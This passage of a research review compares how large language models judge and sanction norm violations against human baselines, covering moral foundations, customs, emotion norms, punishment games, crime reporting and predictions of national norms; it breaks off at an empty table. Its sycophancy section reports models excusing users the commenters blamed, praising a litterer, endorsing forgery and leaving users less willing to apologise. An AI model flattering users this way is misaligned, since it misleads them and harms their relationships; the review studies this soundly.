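*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) tested far more models, 21 from six developers, but compared them only with Americans. The models read 116 short scenarios, most of which violate one moral foundation, and rated how wrong each behaviour was from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Kirgis then subtracted the average American rating, taken from an earlier survey that used the same scenarios, from the models' ratings to get a strictness offset for each foundation.

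On average, the models were stricter than Americans about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, they would tend to judge a student who copies a classmate's answers more harshly than Americans would, and a girl who takes the car against her father's orders less harshly.

The gap was largest for loyalty, and OpenAI's models judged disloyalty especially leniently. One explanation, which Kirgis suggests but did not test, is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately train for. In one scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year, and a model trained to be honest may judge that leniently.

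Loyalty also stood out in a principal component analysis, which looks for the main ways in which models' ratings differ. The first component mostly reflected how seriously models took loyalty, and the second contrasted sanctity with fairness and liberty. Models therefore differed in more than overall strictness, which would have produced one main component with about equal contributions from every foundation. Models that were severe about loyalty tended to be severe about authority and sanctity as well. Care and fairness were not strongly related, even though the theory groups them together.

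Models from the same developer tended to cluster. Those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American ratings, while the more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were further away. For almost every developer, larger and newer models had moved away from the American average, becoming more lenient about loyalty and authority and stricter about care, fairness and liberty. This trend still needs checking, because there were only two to six models per developer.

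The pattern differs with other models and another human baseline. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) gave small open models a Norwegian questionnaire about moral foundations and compared their answers with those of 1,282 Norwegians. Google's Gemma 4 scored 33 for both care and fairness, against about 27 for people, but was close to them on loyalty, authority and purity. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B put more weight on purity (another name for sanctity) than Norwegians did, scoring 26.7 against their 20.0, whereas Kirgis's models were more lenient about it than Americans were. The two studies are not direct replications, because the questionnaire measures how much weight someone gives to a principle, while the scenarios measure how wrong they consider a particular act.

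### Customs, preferences and everyday disputes

Kirgis also included scenarios that break a social norm without violating a moral foundation, such as using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. Only the models from Meta and xAI rated these at least as severely as Americans did. The others rated them about 0 on average. Those models seem loose about harmless oddity, but the question asked how *wrong* the behaviour was, so a model could judge the rotary phone very odd and still answer 0.

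Models are stricter when a scenario involves a particular country's customs. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces a test called PACT, in which a local custom conflicts with somebody's personal preference. For example, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. The model chooses between following the custom and allowing the preference. The test has 318,720 versions, which vary the country and the age and gender of both people. GPT-4o wrote the preferences, and human annotators judged 96 per cent of a sample plausible.

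Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in 63 of the scenarios and what would be socially appropriate. The table shows how often people and models allowed the preference. The figures for people are simple averages across the five countries.

| | Would do personally (%) | Socially appropriate (%) |
|---|---|---|
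| People | 29 | 28 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 65 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 43 | 9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11 | 3 |

People usually followed the custom too. But when asked what is appropriate, five of the six models allowed the preference less often than people in any of the five countries, though DeepSeek did so only by a small margin. In that sense, these five models represent customs as stronger than people do. The models' answers varied much more when the question was what they would do personally. Mistral was well above the human average on one question and well below it on the other, so averaging its two results would make it look close to the human average.

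In the full test, the country made a large difference. The models allowed the preference in 2.7 per cent of cases for the strictest country and 35.2 per cent for the most lenient. They were generally more permissive in Western and Latin American settings than in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Age and gender hardly mattered, as the models allowed the preference 1.4 percentage points more often for younger people than for older ones, and 0.8 points more often for women than for men.

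Borah and colleagues mention tightness theory as one way to interpret the differences between countries, but warn that the models may be reproducing stereotypes. The scenarios also differ between countries. If one country's scenarios are about funerals and another's are about tipping, the model may be responding to the type of custom rather than the country.

The model mattered even more than the country. On the scenarios from one of PACT's two sources, rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for Mistral to 34.2 per cent for Llama. Models also differed in which customs they would relax. When both people preferred to ignore a custom about how to communicate, Llama allowed it in 85 per cent of cases, Qwen in 46 per cent, DeepSeek in 35 per cent and Mistral never. In a scenario about planning a wedding in China, DeepSeek always allowed the couple their privacy, while Llama and Qwen did so 44 per cent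 of the time. These examples come from a close reading of selected cases, so they illustrate how profiles can differ but can't establish a profile for any model.

PACT measures how strongly a model favours following a custom, not how harshly it judges someone who doesn't. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to judge the behaviour in 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have acted badly. They had the posts rewritten so that models would be less likely to recognise them. Each model judged a dilemma once for every human verdict on it, so that the team could compare the share of model verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable with the share of human verdicts that did.

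The models mostly agreed with commenters when the commenters were nearly unanimous, but when commenters were evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's models was off by about 34 percentage points on average. Even the best-performing models often repeated the same verdict, usually "acceptable". This may be partly because autonomy accounted for 22 per cent of the values the models mentioned in their explanations but only 5.5 per cent of those people mentioned. gpt-4o-mini, which condemned fare-dodging almost without exception, was therefore one of a group of models that leaned towards leniency in quarrels among family and friends.

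Models differ in how strictly they judge everyday situations in general. Rai and colleagues found that all the open models they tested rated situations as more wrong than Americans did, while the closed models, except Claude, were close to the human ratings.

### Emotions in institutions

People also hold norms about feelings. A defendant who looks proud in court may offend people even if he does nothing wrong. *Feeling Rules in Language Models* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such norms with the Feeling Rules Atlas, 1,320 scenarios set in courts, police encounters, welfare offices, hospitals, schools and workplaces. Each scenario gives a person one of two roles, such as judge or defendant, and describes what happened, what the person feels, how strongly, and whether the feeling is private or public.

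Six models labelled each feeling as appropriate, inappropriate or dependent on circumstances. The prompt asked for the typical social judgment in that setting, not the model's own ideals. An implicit measure, used on four of the models, compared the probabilities each model assigned to "acceptable" and "unacceptable" as the missing word in a sentence saying that most people in the setting would consider the feeling to be ___. This could reveal a judgment that the model softens when asked directly.

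Five graduate students labelled 480 of the scenarios in the same way. The last two columns show how often each model was harsher or more lenient than the majority of the students.

| Model | Labelled inappropriate (%) | Implicitly unacceptable (%) | Harsher than annotators (%) | More lenient than annotators (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.1 | 54.8 | 17.1 | 18.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 14.8 | 18.1 |
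| GPT-5 | 38.2 | not tested | 10.4 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek | 34.9 | 69.8 | 8.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.2 | 43.4 | 7.5 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.5 | not tested | 5.8 | 41.1 |

Llama and Claude disapproved of more than twice as many feelings as Gemini did. But all six models were more often lenient than harsh compared with the annotators, so Llama and Claude were strict only relative to the other models. The annotators were five social science and psychology students, which is a narrow baseline, and they agreed only moderately with one another.

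The models were strictest about feelings in court and in encounters with the police, and most lenient in workplaces and schools. They disapproved more of public feelings than private ones, and tolerated anger more in people with authority than in those without it. The order of the settings is more trustworthy than the size of the differences. The paper describes its regression coefficients as changes in probability, but the coefficient of 0.42 for each step of emotional intensity would add up to 1.68 over the scale's four steps, and a probability can't change by more than 1.

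Fan and colleagues also compared the models' profiles for public feelings of moderate intensity. They calculated how often each model disapproved of each emotion in each role, then correlated these rates between models. The correlations measure how similar the profiles' shapes are, regardless of overall strictness. Claude and Qwen had the most similar profiles (r = .73), although Claude disapproved of almost twice as many feelings. DeepSeek and Qwen were nearly equal in overall strictness, but their profiles correlated at only .49. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because the comparison used 132 scenarios to cover 84 combinations of role and emotion. Still, the comparison is the most direct evidence so far that models with similar overall strictness can differ by domain.

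The implicit measure, based on word probabilities, made DeepSeek look twice as strict as its labels did. This measure had no middle option, so feelings that a model had labelled as dependent on circumstances had to count as either acceptable or unacceptable. That could explain the gap for Qwen, which gave this label to 16.8 per cent of the feelings, but not for DeepSeek. Even if all of DeepSeek's 15.7 per cent had counted as unacceptable, its total would have risen only to about 51 per cent, well short of 70. DeepSeek therefore looks lenient by its labels but the strictest of the four models by the implicit measure, and we don't know which is closer to what it would tell an angry benefits claimant in conversation.

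### Other explanations for the differences

Differences in severity might explain part of the pattern. Kirgis compared models and people on the same scenarios, which removes much, but not all, of the problem. Suppose a model exaggerates in every domain, rating acts 3.4 when people rate them 3 and 0.6 when people rate them 1. If most care scenarios are grave and most loyalty scenarios are mild, the model will look strict about care and lenient about loyalty, even though it treats the two domains alike. To rule this out, Kirgis would have to compare offsets for scenarios that people rate as equally wrong.

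Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) did match scenarios for severity in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They used the same collection of scenarios as Kirgis and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, choose the worse of two violations from the same severity band. On average, four of the five ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, so severity doesn't fully explain the order. But most people in an earlier study also ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last, so the order alone doesn't show that models judge these domains differently from people.

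The survey questions are better evidence that severity alone does not explain how strictly models judge violations. People nearly everywhere consider political violence hard to justify, so a model that rated acts only by severity would have rated it at least as harshly as fare-dodging. But gpt-4o-mini often rated political violence near the middle of the scale.

Question format is a more serious concern. Wasson and colleagues presented every pair in both orders to each of five models at six levels of severity. In 26 of the 30 cases, reversing the order changed the model's ranking of the violations or the inconsistencies in it. At one level, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm worst of seven kinds of violation in the original order and second least bad in the reverse order. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but its results matched in only three of six cases.

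For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings that went into it. Averaging over both orders is still the right way to cancel a preference for one position, but the average may describe a tendency that no single set of answers shows. The models in this study answered without reasoning first and might be more consistent with reasoning turned on.

PACT has the same weakness, as its results vary with the order of the options and the source of the scenarios. OLMo chose the custom as the appropriate option 65 per cent of the time when the custom came first and 98 per cent when it came second. DeepSeek allowed the preference in 24 per cent of cases based on Wikipedia articles but only 2 per cent of those based on a collection of etiquette stories, while OLMo went from 3 to 21 per cent. A model's rank can therefore depend on which source is used. The Feeling Rules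 Atlas was less sensitive to rewording, with every model's results correlating at more than .90 across three versions of the instructions.

A general preference for high or low numbers is a less likely explanation for the contrast between the domains. The civic and private questions used the same scale in the same direction, so a preference for low numbers would have made gpt-4o-mini look strict about both.

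Safety training would be a cause of the profile rather than a measurement error, since a model trained to judge tax fraud harshly does judge it harshly. Kirgis thinks the clustering by developer is consistent with an effect of training but can't say at which stage the differences arise. Borah and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found that its effect differed by model. Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen became more accepting of personal preferences, while Mistral and DeepSeek adhered more closely to customs. A simple rule against endorsing illegal acts would not explain why gpt-4o-mini condemned fare-dodging more firmly than political violence.

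The models in these studies are old, which limits what we can say about current ones. No published study appears to repeat the survey questions, Kirgis's offsets or the Feeling Rules Atlas on models released in late 2026. The newest comparison across many developers is *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), which includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It had ten models choose between pairs of acts and scored the acts with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Acts about sanctity had the lowest average rating in every model, and acts about authority had the highest in eight of the ten.

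This suggests that differences between domains persist in newer models and are similar across developers. The differences are also modest. The average gap between authority and sanctity was 47 points, which under the usual chess rating formula means a model would choose the authority act over the sanctity act about 57 per cent of the time. The ratings only compare acts with one another, so they can't show whether the models are stricter or more lenient than people.

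The evidence therefore supports scoring domains separately more strongly than it supports any particular score. Differences between domains appear in studies with different questions, models and human baselines, and neither severity nor a preference for certain numbers explains all of them. But the finding that models are harsh about civic dishonesty is based on four questions to one older model, and most of the evidence that they apply Western leniency about private life to other cultures comes from five other questions to the same model. The evidence that models are lenient about loyalty is broader, covering 21 models, but it compares them only with American ratings and does not check whether the difference remains at equal severity. Anyone who needs to know how strictly a current model judges fare-dodging or adultery will have to test that model.

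## How models punish violations, and whom

Researchers have studied how models would treat someone who breaks a norm by asking the models how bystanders would react, letting them pay to punish someone, asking whether they would report a crime, and examining their replies to users who have done something wrong. Models tend to sanction people in a scenario more readily than humans do, but they sanction the users they are talking to much less readily than humans do.

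### What bystanders would do and should do

Rai and colleagues gave the 450 everyday violations in NormReact to six models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B. They asked each model how family and close friends, colleagues and acquaintances, and strangers would react to each violation, and how each group should react.

The American raters expected more restraint from people who knew the violator less well. Doing nothing rose from 22 per cent of the reactions they chose for family and close friends to 38 per cent for colleagues and acquaintances and 60 per cent for strangers, while confrontation became rarer. This pattern reflects a metanorm about who has the standing to object. If a man never repays his friends, his sister might well lecture him, but a stranger who did so after overhearing the story would seem to be breaking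 a norm too.

The models chose gossip and verbal confrontation much more often than people did for all three groups of observers. The largest excess was in the open models' predictions for acquaintances, which overestimated gossip by up to 66 per cent. The closed models and GPT-OSS shifted towards doing nothing when the observers were strangers. When asked what observers *should* do instead of what they would do, the models switched from gossip to verbal confrontation, which is more direct, whereas people preferred restraint in answer to both questions. The models therefore overestimate how often people punish violations and also recommend sanctions that people would not.

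The models also predicted different emotions in bystanders than people did. Open models predicted too much anger and disgust, and closed models too much contempt from acquaintances and strangers. Shame and guilt made up about 19 per cent of the emotions people chose for family and close friends, but only 4 to 11 per cent of those the models chose. A mother whose son insults a waiter, for example, might be so ashamed that she apologises to the waiter. Models predict this kind of reaction less often, so the bystanders they describe are more likely to condemn the violator without feeling involved.

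The models' accuracy fell with social distance. Rai and colleagues reduced every reaction to "sanction" or "no sanction" and calculated an F1 score, which is high only if a model predicts most of the sanctions that people expected and few that they didn't. The average score for what observers would do was .8 for family and close friends, .7 for acquaintances and .48 for strangers. Another passage in the paper gives .69 for family and close friends and .56 for acquaintances, so the exact levels are uncertain. Scores for what observers should do were generally lower.

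A model whose predictions did not depend on who was watching would show a similar fall. If it always predicted a sanction, its F1 score would be .88 when people expected a sanction in 78 per cent of cases, but only .57 when they expected one in 40 per cent. The results could therefore mean that the models' predictions depend mainly on the violation and too little on the relationship.

In people's answers, the chance of a sanction rose gradually with the strength of the observer's emotion, but in several models' answers a sanction was already close to certain when the emotion was moderate, especially for acquaintances and strangers. The pattern was similar when Rai and colleagues used ratings of wrongness instead of emotion. A model like this would react to a queue-jumper about as readily as to a thief. Part of the difference may arise because the analysis counts gossip as a sanction, just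 as it counts physical confrontation, so a model that expects gossip about nearly everything will be close to certain of a sanction even when the emotion is moderate.

Claude predicted too few reactions from strangers, and Llama predicted too many. When Claude predicted a reaction, people agreed 80 per cent of the time, but it missed 27 per cent of the reactions that people expected. Llama missed only 4 per cent, but people agreed with just 69 per cent of its predictions. Rai and colleagues conclude that Claude treats intervention by strangers as acceptable too rarely and Llama too often. The figures seem to come from the test of observers' anger, contempt and disgust, though, because they imply F1 scores of about .76 and .80, far above the .48 average for strangers' sanctions. If so, they show how often each model expects strangers to condemn someone, which is not quite the same as expecting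 them to intervene.

All the raters were American, and Rai and colleagues did not test other wordings of the prompt. They expect the results to hold up, but reversing the order of options has changed models' answers in several other tests. They also point out that people may overestimate how often others punish, in which case models are even further from what bystanders really do. The scenarios cover five moral foundations, with about 90 for each, but the main results pool them, so they don't show whether models punish disloyalty more readily than harm. The analysis by foundation is in an online appendix.

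### Paying to punish a stranger

Third-party punishment experiments, unlike gossip predictions, require the punisher to give something up, even if only notionally. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults on a game of this kind. In each of 60 trials, two players had earned 30 points together, and one of them divided these. The split was either equal or favoured the divider, from 16–14 up to 20–10. The participant had 10 points of their own, and could either accept the split or give up some of their points to wipe out everything the divider had kept. The number required varied from 0 to 9.

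The models were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two that reason before they answer, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each played the game 1,017 times, each time with the age, gender and questionnaire scores of a different human participant. Without these profiles, the models behaved less like people.

All four models punished more often than people. The estimated odds of punishment were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models' punishment rate jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. The game's only penalty takes all of the divider's points, so a divider punished for keeping one point more than half would lose all 16. People left this split unpunished more often than the models did.

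People also punished less when punishing cost more, and cost discouraged the models less. On the team's index of this effect, where a negative score means that cost discouraged punishment, people scored −0.29, o3-mini −0.23, DeepSeek-R1 −0.18 and DeepSeek-V3 −0.09. GPT-3.5 scored +0.14, meaning that it punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closest to people.

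A model has nothing to lose because its points are imaginary, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the people had very little to lose either. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so even the most expensive punishment cost them less than a tenth of a yuan, and they still responded to the price.

Liu and colleagues also found that asking about feelings makes both people and models more punitive. In the main experiment, participants rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, and how strongly, before deciding whether to punish, and punishment fell when the team removed these questions. The questions had a larger effect on GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models than on people, and about the same effect on o3-mini as on people.

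*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same game to test how five models, including GPT-4o, and 54 people respond to inequity. DeepSeek-V3 again punished most, largely regardless of the price. The GPT models punished about as much as the average person overall, but more when the split was very unequal. Llama 3 8B punished often but distinguished less between slight and serious unfairness. Qwen 2.5 7B rarely punished anyone, so models are not always harsher than people.

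GPT-3.5 punished far more often than people in one study and about as often in the other. The two studies share two authors and most of the design, so the difference probably comes from the human samples or the profiles given to the models. People varied widely in how often they punished, so an average based on 54 of them is an unreliable baseline. The results for DeepSeek-V3 are more convincing because they are similar in both studies.

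Li and Shirado (2025) found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that reasoning can change how often a model punishes. In their third-party game, everyone starts with 100 points, and one player gains 30 by making another lose 50. The model can spend 6 points to take 30 from the offender. In a second game, the model itself is the victim. It has given its partner 50 points and received nothing in return, and it can again spend 6 points to take 30 from the offender. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model punished.

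| Model | Reasoning | Punished someone who took from a third party | Punished someone who gave the model nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 98 | 13 |
| o1 | Yes | 59 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 81 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 95 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 100 | 79 |

OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less in both games. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's punished less on their own behalf but slightly more for a third party. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning makes models more self-interested, since it also made them less willing to share. That would explain why o1 kept its 6 points, but not why DeepSeek-R1 gave up points to punish every time.

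GPT-4o nearly always punished someone who took from a third party, but rarely punished someone who failed to repay its own generosity. Taking points is arguably worse than not giving any, so the difference may not be due only to who was wronged. Still, Gemini 2.0 Flash punished both every time, which suggests that GPT-4o may be stricter on others' behalf than on its own. Li and Shirado had no human players and tested only one cost of punishing, so their results can't show whether these models punish more than people do or how they respond to changes in cost.

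All the models in these games date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may weigh cost more carefully, given the differences between reasoning and non-reasoning models, but they wouldn't necessarily punish less.

### Reporting a crime

Some sanctions involve reporting the violator to an authority. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested whether six models would report a crime, and whether their decision depended on who had committed it. The crimes were fraud, burglary and assault, each at four levels of severity. Fraud, for example, ranged from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a departmental budget by $20,000 with fabricated paperwork. The culprit could be a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness.

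For each case, the researchers asked the models whether it is right to report it, whether people report it, and whether they would report it themselves. The models nearly always judged reporting to be right, with median rates above 90 per cent. They predicted that people would report only about half the time. Their own decisions matched their judgments of what was right, and they chose to report in more than 90 per cent of cases on average.

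In one case, the witness's best friend breaks into a house and steals valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. But it predicted that people wouldn't do it, because of loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend. Its support for reporting fits Kirgis's finding that models judge disloyalty more leniently than Americans do.

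For all three questions, models were more likely to favour reporting when the crime was more serious, and less likely when the culprit was closer to the witness. The effect of closeness was much stronger in their predictions about people than in their own decisions.

The study can't show whether models report more than people would, because it has no data on what people do in these cases. Four annotators judged 80 of the scenarios, and the models' answers correlated strongly with theirs. The study uses this agreement to check the models' predictions of what people *do*, but the annotators judged whether each case *should* be reported. The prediction that half of people would stay silent may be accurate or far too high.

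The questions also didn't specify whether reporting meant, for example, mentioning a padded $20 receipt to the finance department or calling the police, which is much more severe. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave no usable answer to 18 per cent of the questions about its own decision. The contrast may also depend on how developers train a model. When the researchers tested four versions of the open model OLMo, one predicted that people would report more often (75 per cent) than it chose to do so itself (60 per cent).

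Closeness has opposite effects on reporting and confrontation. NormReact's raters expected family and close friends to confront a violator more often than strangers would, while the models in this study expected them to report the violator less often. This makes sense, since a sister might shout at her brother for falsifying his expenses but never tell his employer. A test that combined confrontation and reporting into one score would miss both effects. This is another reason to score each kind of sanction separately, as the study of metanorms in 57 societies also suggested.

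### When the user broke the norm

Many models seem reluctant to sanction users who describe their own violations. Most early work on sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, tested whether models accept a user's false claims. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's self-image too much, for example by excusing what they did or softening criticism.

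The team tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have acted badly. In each case, commenters had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models reassured the user, avoided direct criticism or accepted the user's version of events 46 percentage points more often than the commenters did.

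One user had visited a park with no bins and left their rubbish hanging from a tree. The top human comment said the user was in the wrong because parks without bins expect visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said the user was not in the wrong and called their intention to clean up "commendable". The example comes from an earlier version of the study, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Overall, the eight models in that version cleared 42 per cent of the users whom commenters had blamed, with rates for individual models ranging from 18 to 65 per cent.

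*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate. The 11 models tested endorsed the user's actions in 51 per cent of posts where commenters blamed the user. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions 48 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed these 47 per cent of the time.

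The 47 per cent figure excludes replies that neither endorsed the action nor objected to it. The typical model endorsed or objected to only about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements. It therefore explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements, objected to a similar number and passed no judgment on the rest. This looks more like reluctance to rebuke users than approval of forgery, though a user may take the lack of objection as permission.

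The 51 per cent also overstates the difference between models and people. The human rate for these posts is zero by design, because the researchers selected posts on which commenters had blamed the user. Any judge who sometimes disagreed with the commenters would therefore look lenient. Testing whether a model is biased towards the user also requires knowing how often it blames users whom commenters cleared.

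*ELEPHANT* has a better test, which presents both sides of the same quarrel. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which commenters had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. The models then judged whether the narrator of each version was in the wrong. In 48 per cent of the pairs, they cleared the narrator in both versions. On the forum, clearing the poster normally means that the other person is at fault. Read literally, then, the models blamed each person in the opponent's version and excused them in their own. But the models had only two answers to choose from and couldn't answer that nobody was to blame. GPT-4o's rewrites may also have made the wrongdoers sound more reasonable.

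Other evidence suggests that who tells the story matters more than whether the text says "I". In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 posts from the same forum and let them blame the user, the other person, both or neither. Another model then rewrote each post in the third person, so that it was about "the main person" instead of the user. If the models went easy on someone only for being the user, the rewrite should have made them blame that person more.

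Rewriting the posts in the third person changed 27 per cent of the verdicts, compared with about 8 per cent when models judged an unchanged post again. But the models did not judge the main person consistently more harshly. They blamed one person alone less often and blamed both people or neither more often. The third-person version still told the story as the user had told it, whereas *ELEPHANT* switched to the other person's account. Models may therefore favour the narrator's version of events rather than the user.

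*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) instead told models to imagine that they were either the narrator of a dilemma or the narrator's opponent. Like people, the models judged the narrator's conduct very differently depending on whose side they took. GPT-4o's average rating was 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the opponent, while Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 3.83 to 2.28.

The format of the question had a larger effect than the point of view. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva required a verdict followed by an explanation, the models blamed the user alone in 38 per cent of cases. When they gave the models the post without any instructions, this fell to 9 per cent. In 21 per cent of these free replies the models reached no verdict, and they generally offered reassurance and practical advice. Across all format changes, the models switched from blaming the user to clearing them 1,715 times, and in the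 other direction 395 times. A language model classified the free replies, but two human annotators agreed with each other 89 per cent of the time on whether a reply blamed the user, so this distinction seems fairly reliable. An examiner who used only forced verdicts would therefore overestimate how strict users will find these models.

Models do not always agree with what users say about themselves. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models blamed the user alone 1.9 percentage points more often. Adding that most people thought the user had overreacted raised blame by 4.3 points. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* found that moral sycophancy depends on the context and the domain, and that strong pressure towards approval had little effect or backfired. If leniency towards users varies by domain, researchers should profile it too.

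Leniency also depends on how people access the model and what they write. Social sycophancy can differ between a chat app and the developer interface that most researchers use, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026). *SyPS* (2026) warns that neutral test prompts may underestimate sycophancy, because real users often express distress, confidence or a wish for approval. There is some evidence from one model that reasoning helps. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week student project, Wang found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek-R1.

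One purpose of a sanction is to make the offender reconsider, and leniency towards users can have the opposite effect. In an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

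### How far the measures agree

In NormReact and the two punishment games with human players, most of the models tested sanctioned people described in scenarios more than humans did. The reporting study is consistent with this but has no human baseline. The results on users suggest that models are more lenient than humans when the user is the offender. GPT-4o, for example, punished a stranger's offence 98 times out of 100 but praised the intentions of a user who had left rubbish in a tree.

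Training may explain the contrast. *ELEPHANT* found that the human preference ratings used in training reward social sycophancy. People in a made-up scenario can't rate the model, so it is under less pressure to be gentle with them. Rai and colleagues suggest that harshness towards third parties could come from training on text with more outrage than restraint, or from training that rewards decisive answers. Neither explanation has direct experimental support yet.

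The contrast also needs a fairer test, because the games involve plain unfairness between strangers, while the Reddit posts are long, one-sided accounts of quarrels between people who know each other. The human baselines differ too, since Reddit commenters are anonymous and are invited to pass judgment, which probably makes them blunter than a friend would be in person. A better test would describe the same offence in the first and the third person and collect replies to both versions from people and models. People are often gentler with someone they are talking to, so a model is too lenient towards users only if it softens its response more than people do.

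Results for particular models are less consistent across the measures. DeepSeek-V3 punished most consistently in the games, but a DeepSeek model was among the more tolerant in Fan and colleagues' test of emotions. Claude Opus 4.5 rated NormReact's violations as less wrong than people did, while Claude Sonnet 4 disapproved of more than half of the emotions in Fan's test. Llama models were fairly strict in both of these tests, but an older Llama was the most willing to let people ignore customs in the study by Borah and colleagues. These comparisons mix different versions of each model, and nobody has run all the tests on the same models.

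None of this research yet provides a tightness profile for sanctions. The games cover only unfair shares and taking from others, the reporting study combines fraud with burglary and assault, and most of the evidence on users comes from private quarrels. A bus company couldn't learn from these studies whether its chatbot would be harder on fare-dodgers than on noisy passengers, even for an older model.

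## How well models adjust to a named society

A model's default judgments fit some societies better than others. For example, when Vicario and colleagues asked gpt-4o-mini about divorce and abortion without naming a country, its answers stayed near the Western range in every language. Naming the society in the prompt can improve the fit only if the model has learned how people there judge behaviour and the prompt gets it to use what it has learned.

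### Predicting American norms

The most favourable evidence comes from the United States. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, researchers had four models predict how Americans would rate 555 everyday scenarios, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They asked each model about every scenario five times and averaged the answers. The human ratings came from 555 Americans, recruited online in 2023 to balance gender, age, education and political views.

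The researchers measured how far each model's predictions and each participant's own ratings were from the average human rating. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to the average than 99.5 per cent of them, GPT-5 than 99.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 than 98 per cent. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, but even when the researchers rounded the models' predictions too, every model was still closer to the average than at least 96 per cent of participants.

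The comparison favours the models somewhat, because they predicted an average while the participants gave their own judgments. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus, but knows that most people disapprove, would count as inaccurate. The researchers reply that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is. They also suggest a fairer test, in which people predict the average too.

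The models tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.73 for reading in church, but people gave it 6.43, perhaps because they were thinking of hymns and scripture. All four models overestimated how acceptable Americans find kissing at the movies and underestimated how acceptable they find mumbling there. The correlations between different models' errors ranged from .29 to .60, so checking one model's estimate against another's may not reveal an error.

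### Telling 90 societies apart

To find out whether a model adjusts to a named society, researchers have to ask it about the same scenarios in many societies. Accuracy about one country doesn't show that a model can tell countries apart. People nearly everywhere think laughing is more appropriate at a party than at a funeral, so a model that gave the American answer for every country would still get a lot right.

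NormAd, an earlier test by Rao and colleagues (2025), had models judge the social acceptability of etiquette situations from 75 countries. Eriksson and colleagues argue that sorting scenarios into acceptable and unacceptable is not enough, because societies also differ in how acceptable they find something. Their benchmark therefore had models predict each scenario's average GSEN rating in each society. They tested GPT-5 first and noticed two patterns in its answers. Before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they publicly registered the prediction that these models would show the same patterns, and all three did.

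One of the patterns was that the model made societies look too alike. The table shows this and several other results.

| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Strictness offset | Respondents outperformed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
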